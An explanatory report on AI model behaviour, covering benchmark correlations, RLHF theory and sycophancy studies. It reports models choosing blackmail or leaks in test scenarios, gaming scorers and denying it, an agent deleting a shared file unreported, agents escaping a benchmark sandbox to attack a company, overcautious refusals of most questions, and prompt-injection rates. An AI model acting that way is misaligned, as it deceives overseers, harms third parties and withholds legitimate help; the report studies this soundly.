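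The comparison of knowledge with behaviour needs the same caution. Each model's knowledge score was the average of its standardised results on MMLU and GPQA, and the two behavioural outcomes came from outside the four benchmarks. Knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success on 40 customer-service tasks for a retailer, over 20 models. The other outcome came from fictional scenarios in which an agent has the opportunity to blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding this behaviour was −0.44 over 21 models, so the more knowledgeable models tended to do better at customer service but to blackmail or leak more often in these scenarios.

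The team then added 19 more models to the blackmail and leaking test. The correlation was +0.07 among the new models and −0.16 for all 40 together. We can't be sure that the relationship is weaker among the added models, because the 95% interval for the change from the original estimate runs from −0.25 to +0.78. The scenarios are also fictional, and each model took the test only once. But neither set of models supports the idea that knowledge makes an agent less likely to blackmail people, and the larger set only weakly supports the idea that it makes blackmail more likely.

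The developer seemed to matter more. After allowing for knowledge, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on blackmail and leaking, and for more than half on resistance to jailbreaks. Each developer contributed only a few models, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have found a cause. Still, the result fits Ren, Agarwal and colleagues' explanation that honesty depends more on design decisions and fine-tuning than on scale.

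One safety score, AgentHarm, did predict another. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was +0.72 across 19 models, after controlling for knowledge. Resampling the developers gives a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this is ordinary convergent validity. A customer worried about harmful requests can take some reassurance from either test, but AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only +0.13.

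### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking means getting a good result by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or the set-up instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that did this on METR's own tests, for example by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When asked about it, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would not want it. They had cheated despite having the kind of knowledge that a test like ETHICS rewards.

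The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in 2026. In cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, it asked five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find hidden strings of text in a simulated computer system. All five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

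A wider comparison appeared in December 2026, when the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Each model tries every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

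| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, so capability and good behaviour seem to go together here. But the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of those companies' training. The margins are also wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leaders could easily change.

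The rates depend heavily on the scenarios, so it makes little sense to compare figures from different tests. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates between 0% and 13.9%. Some of the behaviour may also not be cheating in the ordinary sense. The agent that deleted the other team's file may have failed to check who was using it, which would be carelessness or a lack of skill.

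More capable models may also cheat in different ways. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns on the dangers of AI, cites several sources that report longer and more complex exploits. If exploits are changing in this way, a falling rate of cheating could partly reflect cases that evaluators miss, and the published rates can't show whether it does.

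A model that rarely cheats may still be easy to manipulate, or the reverse. Gray Swan's tracker also covers prompt injection, on which Google's models did best. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3% against an open model from Nvidia (iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). An earlier competition, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models, found little connection between a model's capability and its security (The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*).

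### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Most knowledge tests give no marks for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed a test called AA-Omniscience to measure this habit, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

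A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 75%, because it gave wrong answers to 30 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

A capable model can still guess often. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro did very well on capability tests but had a hallucination rate of 88%, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of declining.

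In these results, knowing the answers is clearly separate from declining to guess. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model in September 2026, with 67% of its answers correct, while the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can easily get a low rate by declining nearly every question. Two Claude models that OpenAI tested in 2025 avoided false statements by refusing up to 70% of the questions, which made them much less useful (The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*).

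Developers can reduce guessing without reducing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was at least as accurate.

Some measures of general capability already give credit for not guessing. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* shows that version 5.0 of the firm's overall index gives this 5% of the weight. That index would therefore correlate somewhat with a test of honesty just because of how the index is built.

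### Fewer accidents

Many of the harms people worry about are accidents, and more capable models should cause fewer of them. A model that knows more about drug interactions is less likely to recommend a dangerous combination, whatever its tendencies. Ren, Basart and colleagues describe the usual assumption that greater capability improves safety across the board, and agree that it improves some safety properties, including truthfulness.

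A model can make fewer false statements by knowing more or by guessing less, and the hallucination rate allows a rough comparison of the two. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, so that 30% of all its responses are wrong. If it learns enough to answer 70% correctly but still guesses on 60% of the rest, the share of wrong responses falls to 18%. If it learns nothing but guesses on only 20% of the questions it can't answer, the share falls to 10%. Greater capability reduces false statements here even with no change in behaviour, but a change in behaviour can reduce them more.

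The argument is much weaker when the harm is deliberate. Ren, Basart and colleagues also tested models for knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, counting less knowledge as safer. The correlations between these safety scores and capability ranged from −0.81 to −0.88. This is close to inevitable, since general scientific knowledge includes dangerous knowledge, but it means a malicious user gets more help from a stronger model unless its developer adds effective safeguards.

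Capability also affects how much damage a single lapse can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated system and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Less capable agents that were equally inclined to cheat would probably not have escaped.

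## How does training on human preferences change behaviour?

Preference training probably causes some of the differences in behaviour between one developer's models and another's. The people who compare responses usually judge overall quality, but the training can also change traits they never considered.

### From comparisons to rewards

Many requests have no single correct answer. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can say which poem is better, but no program can check the poems against an answer key. In a survey of the same name, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

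The standard procedure comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples to teach the model to answer questions. People then compared the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their choices. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the model to write responses that the reward model scored highly. Lambert notes that training recipes now have more stages, and that most of the popular public datasets for preference training contain judgements from a strong language model rather than people.

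To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a lead of one unit gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward of 3 means nothing until someone compares it with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

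The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They adjust it to minimise the average of

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

over all the comparisons. If the response that people chose is one unit ahead, this loss is 0.31. If it is one unit behind, the loss is 1.31, so the fitting pushes the two rewards towards the order that people gave them.

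### Staying close to the starting model

The developers could now train the language model to earn as much reward as possible, but the reward model is only an approximation. Liu and colleagues warn that the language model may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without really improving. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away. For each prompt, they look for the probabilities π(y) of the possible responses *y* that maximise

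E_π[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward. In the second, π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses. It is zero if the model has not changed, and it grows quickly if the model often gives responses that the starting model almost never gave. A larger β makes the penalty weaker, so β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. (Some authors use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse.)

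This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(βr(y)).

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by exp(β × reward), and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. To see why this is the best choice, we can take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = (1/β)[log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z]. Putting this into the objective turns it into

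(1/β)[log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)].

The developers cannot change log Z, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when the divergence is zero and π equals π*.

In this solution, training only changes how often the model gives responses it could already give. A response that had zero probability before training would still have zero probability afterwards, however much the raters would have liked it.

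In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced a method (DPO) that aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. DPO writes each reward in terms of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z then cancels out, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

### Why other traits change

In February 2026, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out what happens to any trait of a model's responses. Let g(y) measure the trait. It could be the length of the response, or it could be 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Their theorem gives the change in its average:

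E_π*[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov_π₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Since Z is always positive, a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(βr) among the starting model's responses.

The proof is short. After training, the average of *g* is E_π₀[g exp(βr)] / Z, because the solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(βr)/Z. Z is itself the starting average of exp(βr). Subtracting the old average of *g* therefore leaves

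(E_π₀[g exp(βr)] − E_π₀[g] E_π₀[exp(βr)]) / Z,

and the part in brackets is the definition of the covariance.

The theorem holds even when the trait isn't the reason for the reward. Suppose raters care only about whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer earns one unit more than a wrong one. The starting model is right half the time. It opens 60% of its correct answers with a compliment to the user, but only 20% of its wrong ones, so 40% of all its answers open with a compliment. With β = 1, training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 73%, which raises the share with a compliment from 40% to 49%.

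A recorded preference may not show why a person chose one response over another. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of chatbots. Asked who the South African president was, one model wrote only "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources in case this had changed. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. If these qualities usually occur together in preferred responses, training will probably strengthen all of them.

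### A worked example

Shapira and colleagues mainly study sycophancy, which they define narrowly as agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose a user says that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Also suppose that every response that agrees receives one more unit of reward than every response that corrects.

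With β = 1, training multiplies the weight of the agreeing responses by exp(1), or 2.72, relative to the others. The new rate of agreement is

(0.3 × 2.72) / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 54%.

With β = 2, the multiplier is 7.39 and the rate is 76%. The theorem gives the same result. At β = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.361 and Z is 1.515, so agreement should rise by 0.361/1.515, or about 24 percentage points.

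| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

A model that starts at 1% changes much less, even though the raters' bias is the same. If *p* is the starting rate, the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 30% and 0.0099 at 1%. Training moves probability from one kind of response to the other, so when the model nearly always gives one kind, there is little of the other to promote.

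This suggests that knowledge offers some protection against sycophancy. A model that is sure of a fact, whatever the user believes, will rarely agree with the opposite before preference training, and training won't make it agree much more often. But the protection comes from the model's confidence, whether or not it is correct, so a model that already agrees with the false belief 90% of the time will also change its rate of agreement only a little.

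The protection is also weaker than the change in percentage points makes it look. A rise from 1% to 2.7% nearly triples the number of users whose mistake the model confirms, and with β = 4.6 the rate would reach 50%.

### When training pushes harder

If β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so a trait changes by approximately β times its covariance with the reward r. Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

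The rule can fail under stronger training because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few responses with very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a general example, which we illustrate with our own numbers. Suppose agreeing responses always get a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections are clumsy and get 0, and the other one is excellent and gets 2. The average reward is then 1 for agreement and 0.2 for correction. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 42% at β = 1, then falls to 33% at β = 2 and 17% at β = 3, where the excellent corrections outweigh everything else. The opposite can happen if a few agreeing responses have exceptionally high rewards. A developer who tests a lightly trained model therefore can't assume that further training will continue the trend.

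### Choosing the best of several responses

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates *N* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Developers sometimes fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring responses. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and describes it as one of the most widely used methods of preference training.

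Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this method. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than *y*. The change in a trait is then

N × Cov_π₀(g, U^(N−1)).

Only the order of the scores matters here, so the margin by which a response scores highest does not affect its selection. If every agreeing response about muscle and fat scores higher than every correction, the user sees a correction only when all *N* responses are corrections. If the language model agrees in 30% of its responses, the user sees agreement with probability 1 − 0.7ᴺ, which is 51% for two responses and 76% for four. Selection therefore makes the system that the user talks to more sycophantic without changing the language model.

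### How raters' bias enters the reward

When the reward favours agreement, optimisation strengthens that preference in the model. A reward model may have learned the preference quite accurately from the raters, whereas a verifiable reward would favour agreement only if the automatic check were faulty.

To trace the bias, Shapira and colleagues consider mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Let *P* be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response in such a pair. The bias is the average of the log-odds,

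B = E[log(P / (1 − P))],

over all mixed pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds for a pair are exactly the difference between the two rewards. With unlimited data, *B* is therefore the difference between the average reward for agreeing and the average reward for correcting.

If raters prefer the agreeing response 73% of the time in every mixed pair, *B* is 1, as in the worked example. A much milder bias can have the same effect if training optimises more strongly for the raters' preferences. If raters prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time, *B* is only 0.2, but with β = 5 agreement rises from 30% to 54%.

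The average log-odds and a simple count of wins can favour different responses. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but *B* is −0.09, so light training would make the model agree slightly less. Predicting the effect of a set of comparisons requires knowing how strong the preferences are as well as which side wins more often.

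Raters could favour agreement for at least two reasons. They may find a supportive response more pleasant, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also share it, and so take the correction for a mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person is the most likely to hold the belief in question. They did not test this. In either case, having equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a dispute wouldn't remove the bias, because raters could favour agreement with whichever side the user takes. (Raters also disagree with one another, which a single reward for each response cannot represent.)

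### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues looked for this bias in three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions with an added sign of the user's opinion. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

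For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses written to support the user had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

The same result means these reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. Optimising against them would therefore make a model less sycophantic on some questions and more sycophantic on others. The overall effect would depend on which questions people ask and how confident the model is about each.

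The instructions to support the user may also have made responses sound warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or tone. Also, not every prompt contained a false belief. One of their printed examples asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

In a second experiment, they split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-N selection to a different language model. As *N* increased, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second, as the theory predicts. The setup makes this result more likely, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the winning responses. But the result wasn't guaranteed, because they sorted the prompts using responses written specifically to agree or correct,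 and selected from responses the second model wrote on its own.

They also found that the second model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning against a reward model. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

### Correcting the reward

The obvious remedy is to find raters who don't favour agreement, but Shapira and colleagues think this is often impractical. They propose changing the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty λ from any response that agrees with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

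λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among the starting model's agreeing responses and m₀ is the average among its corrections. In the worked example λ is 1, which exactly cancels the extra unit of reward and leaves agreement at 30%. In the example with a few excellent corrections, λ is 0.5 at β = 1 and zero at β = 3, where training already reduces agreement.

This penalty stops agreement from rising while keeping the model as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary preference training would have produced. It doesn't affect how agreeing responses compare with one another, or how corrections do, so the model still learns to prefer the clearer of two corrections.

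A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The correction has not been fully tested. Shapira and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one. The penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that confirmed 30% of its users' mistakes before preference training would continue to do so afterwards.

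A developer would also need a program that recognises agreement, and would have to know which users are wrong. Both are difficult, because people often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can support a belief by leaving something out. If the program makes systematic mistakes, training against it will teach the model to exploit them. The penalty also covers only agreement. The theorem applies equally to length, flattery and every other trait, and a developer can penalise only traits that someone has thought of.

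### Unlimited data and exact optimisation

The theorems about training describe an ideal case, and Shapira and colleagues are open about this. In their analysis, the reward model has unlimited comparisons to learn from and can represent any pattern of rewards, and the training finds the exact solution. (The best-of-N theorem needs less, because it describes the selection exactly for whatever reward model the developers use.)

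Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, which no set of rewards can produce. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which raters' bias towards agreement is positive (B = 0.32), but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that this reversal cannot happen if the bias is large compared with the errors of fit. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are wrong by 3 percentage points on average, a bias above 0.33 is enough to rule it out, which corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing response about 58% of the time.

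The training is also approximate. Lambert describes how DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and lowers the rejected one more. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that were in none of the comparisons. The reward formula doesn't account for this, because it is derived by assuming that training has found the exact solution for every response.

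The analysis also assumes that developers can set the probabilities of a model's responses to one prompt without affecting its responses to others. But a real model uses the same parameters for all its answers. If raters reward it for agreeing with people about films, it might start to agree with them about medicine too, even if no rater compared responses to a medical question.

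## How much of a model's behaviour comes from preference training?

The most direct way to measure the effect of preference training is to test a model just before and just after it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes this comparison for GPT-4 on a set of professional and academic exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed more, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

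GPT-4's calibration became significantly worse after preference training. Exam scores don't reflect this change because they depend only on which option the model ranks first. Suppose a model gives its top-ranked option a probability of 60% and is right on 60% of such questions. If training raises that probability to 95% without changing the top-ranked option, the model still scores 60% but is now badly overconfident. OpenAI also reported better results on measures of factuality.

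### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model flatter users too much. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the updated model encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

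The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they worried mainly about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

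The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, since people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. The training had a similar weakness because it included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own, but small effects can add up. Suppose correcting a user earns 0.5 more reward than agreeing, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.2 towards agreement. Correction still earns 0.3 more after any one change, but agreement earns 0.1 more after all three. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we don't know how much of the problem came from the user ratings.

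The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

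### Early comparisons

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, by giving them a short biography of a user with strong views and then asking a question about politics, philosophy or language research. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already sided with the user, and RLHF, a form of preference training, neither increased nor removed this tendency. A 2023 study of Google's PaLM models also found sycophancy in large base models, and more of it after they were trained to follow instructions. But when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models the same year, the models showed little or no sycophancy.

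Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, looked at a wider range of behaviour. They used supervised fine-tuning to make four base models, with up to 7 billion parameters, imitate the preferred responses in a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning against a reward model and another with DPO.

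| What they tested | Average change over the whole process | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising wrong actions | 31% better | Both |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% more | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 25% lower | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Revealing private information | 12% more | Preference training |
| Toxic language | Negligible | Small changes that cancelled out |

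The first two changes may have a common cause. The stereotype test counts how often the model says yes when asked whether it agrees with a biased statement. The ethics test counts how often the model wrongly says no when asked whether an action is against human morality. All 983 actions in the ethics test are wrong, so a model that had learned to say yes more often would look both more ethical and more biased. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the stereotype result. Because their ethics test included no acceptable actions, it couldn't show whether the same habit had improved the ethics result.

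OpenAI's training improved GPT-4's factuality, while the training discussed here made smaller models less truthful, so the direction of the effect depends on the data and the rest of the training process. Most of the loss in truthfulness came from training the models to imitate responses that people had preferred, which happened before preference training in the strict sense. Comparing only the first and last models would not have shown this.

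### Sycophancy stage by stage

Many papers on sycophancy attribute it to preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tested that view on three small models whose developers had released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each major stage of training.

They used three tests. In SycEval, the model answers questions in mathematics and medicine and then faces increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score is how often it abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. The second is the opinion test from Perez's study, on which a model that didn't lean towards the user's view would score 50%. In ELEPHANT, the model responds to doubtful statements and requests for advice, and the test measures how often it offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

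| Sycophancy score (%) | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
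| ELEPHANT: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model scored at least 92% as high after supervised fine-tuning as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of only 0.3 points.

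The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference training. It compares Tülu 3's score on the opinion test after supervised fine-tuning (84.8) with its later score (92.0), but a neutral score on this test is 50%, not zero. Measured from 50%, supervised fine-tuning had reached 83% of the later level. Preference training also supplied about a third of Tülu 3's total rise on the test from base model to final model.

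The largest late increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3's opinion score rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Automatic checks of correctness should not favour a user's politics, and Yang and colleagues do not explain the rise.

The researchers also searched the training data for the source of the sycophancy. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. Examples for supervised fine-tuning and for preference training scored about the same on average. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family all came from that stage.

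This is only weak evidence about influence. Preference training depends on the difference between the two responses in a pair. In all three families, the preferred responses activated the sycophantic direction more than the rejected ones did, so a small set of such pairs could have more effect than its size suggests.

### A much larger effect in the same model

Three months earlier, Blank, Ying and colleagues had found a much larger effect in OLMo 3 (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). They asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training with DPO.

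On SycEval, which also tests how the model responds to objections, the same stage raised OLMo 3's score only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The gap between the two tests remains on the log-odds scale, which allows for a model having less room to get worse when it already gives way most of the time. On that scale, the increase was 0.14 on SycEval and 1.24 on the other test. The tests use different questions, and SycEval's rebuttals go on to offer justifications and citations, so preference training may have affected the response to a bare objection more than the response to an argument.

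Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that had written the training pairs. For about half of OLMo 3's preference data, its developers used no judge. They took every preferred response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected response from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, assuming the large model's responses would be better. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way to an objection.

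When the team trained OLMo 3 on only these pairs, it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's responses became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then trained 15 versions with different pairs of writers. If *s_C* is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred responses and *s_R* the rate of the model that wrote the rejected ones, then

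ln(s_C / s_R)

accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. For the original pair it is ln 22.5, or 3.1, and swapping the labels makes it −3.1. This form follows from DPO, whose implied reward is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.

The responses themselves looked harmless. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversations, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. A language model that judged the pairs found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

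The trained model therefore can't have learned sycophancy by copying examples of it, and it didn't learn it from a general bias towards agreement either. It seems to have picked up many slight differences between the two writers and become more like the large one in other ways too. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Much of the effect therefore depended on the contrast with the rejected responses.

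Tülu 3's developers had a language model choose between responses from many different models, and preference training slightly reduced Tülu 3's sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced those responses with pairs from the large and tiny Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled, so this increase came from the choice of responses.

### Two kinds of giving way

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers disagree partly because "sycophancy" covers two behaviours. A model may defer to a claim that appears alongside the question, or it may abandon its answer when the user objects. In October 2026 they used multiple-choice questions to test 13 checkpoints from five families of open models for both behaviours.

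They also separated a model's firmness from the influence of the user's claim. A model's lead is

log p(its own answer) − log p(the suggested answer),

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 30%, so its lead is 0.69. A later version gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.55. If a user suggests the wrong answer and the push is 1.5 in both cases, the base model changes its answer and the later version doesn't, although the suggestion influenced them equally.

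The later stages of training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy mostly changed by a few points. This resembles GPT-4's loss of calibration. A model can therefore appear less sycophantic just because it has become more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's claim influenced them more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in each model family on four datasets, and the final model ranked the sources in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 cases. Later training often increased the differences between sources.

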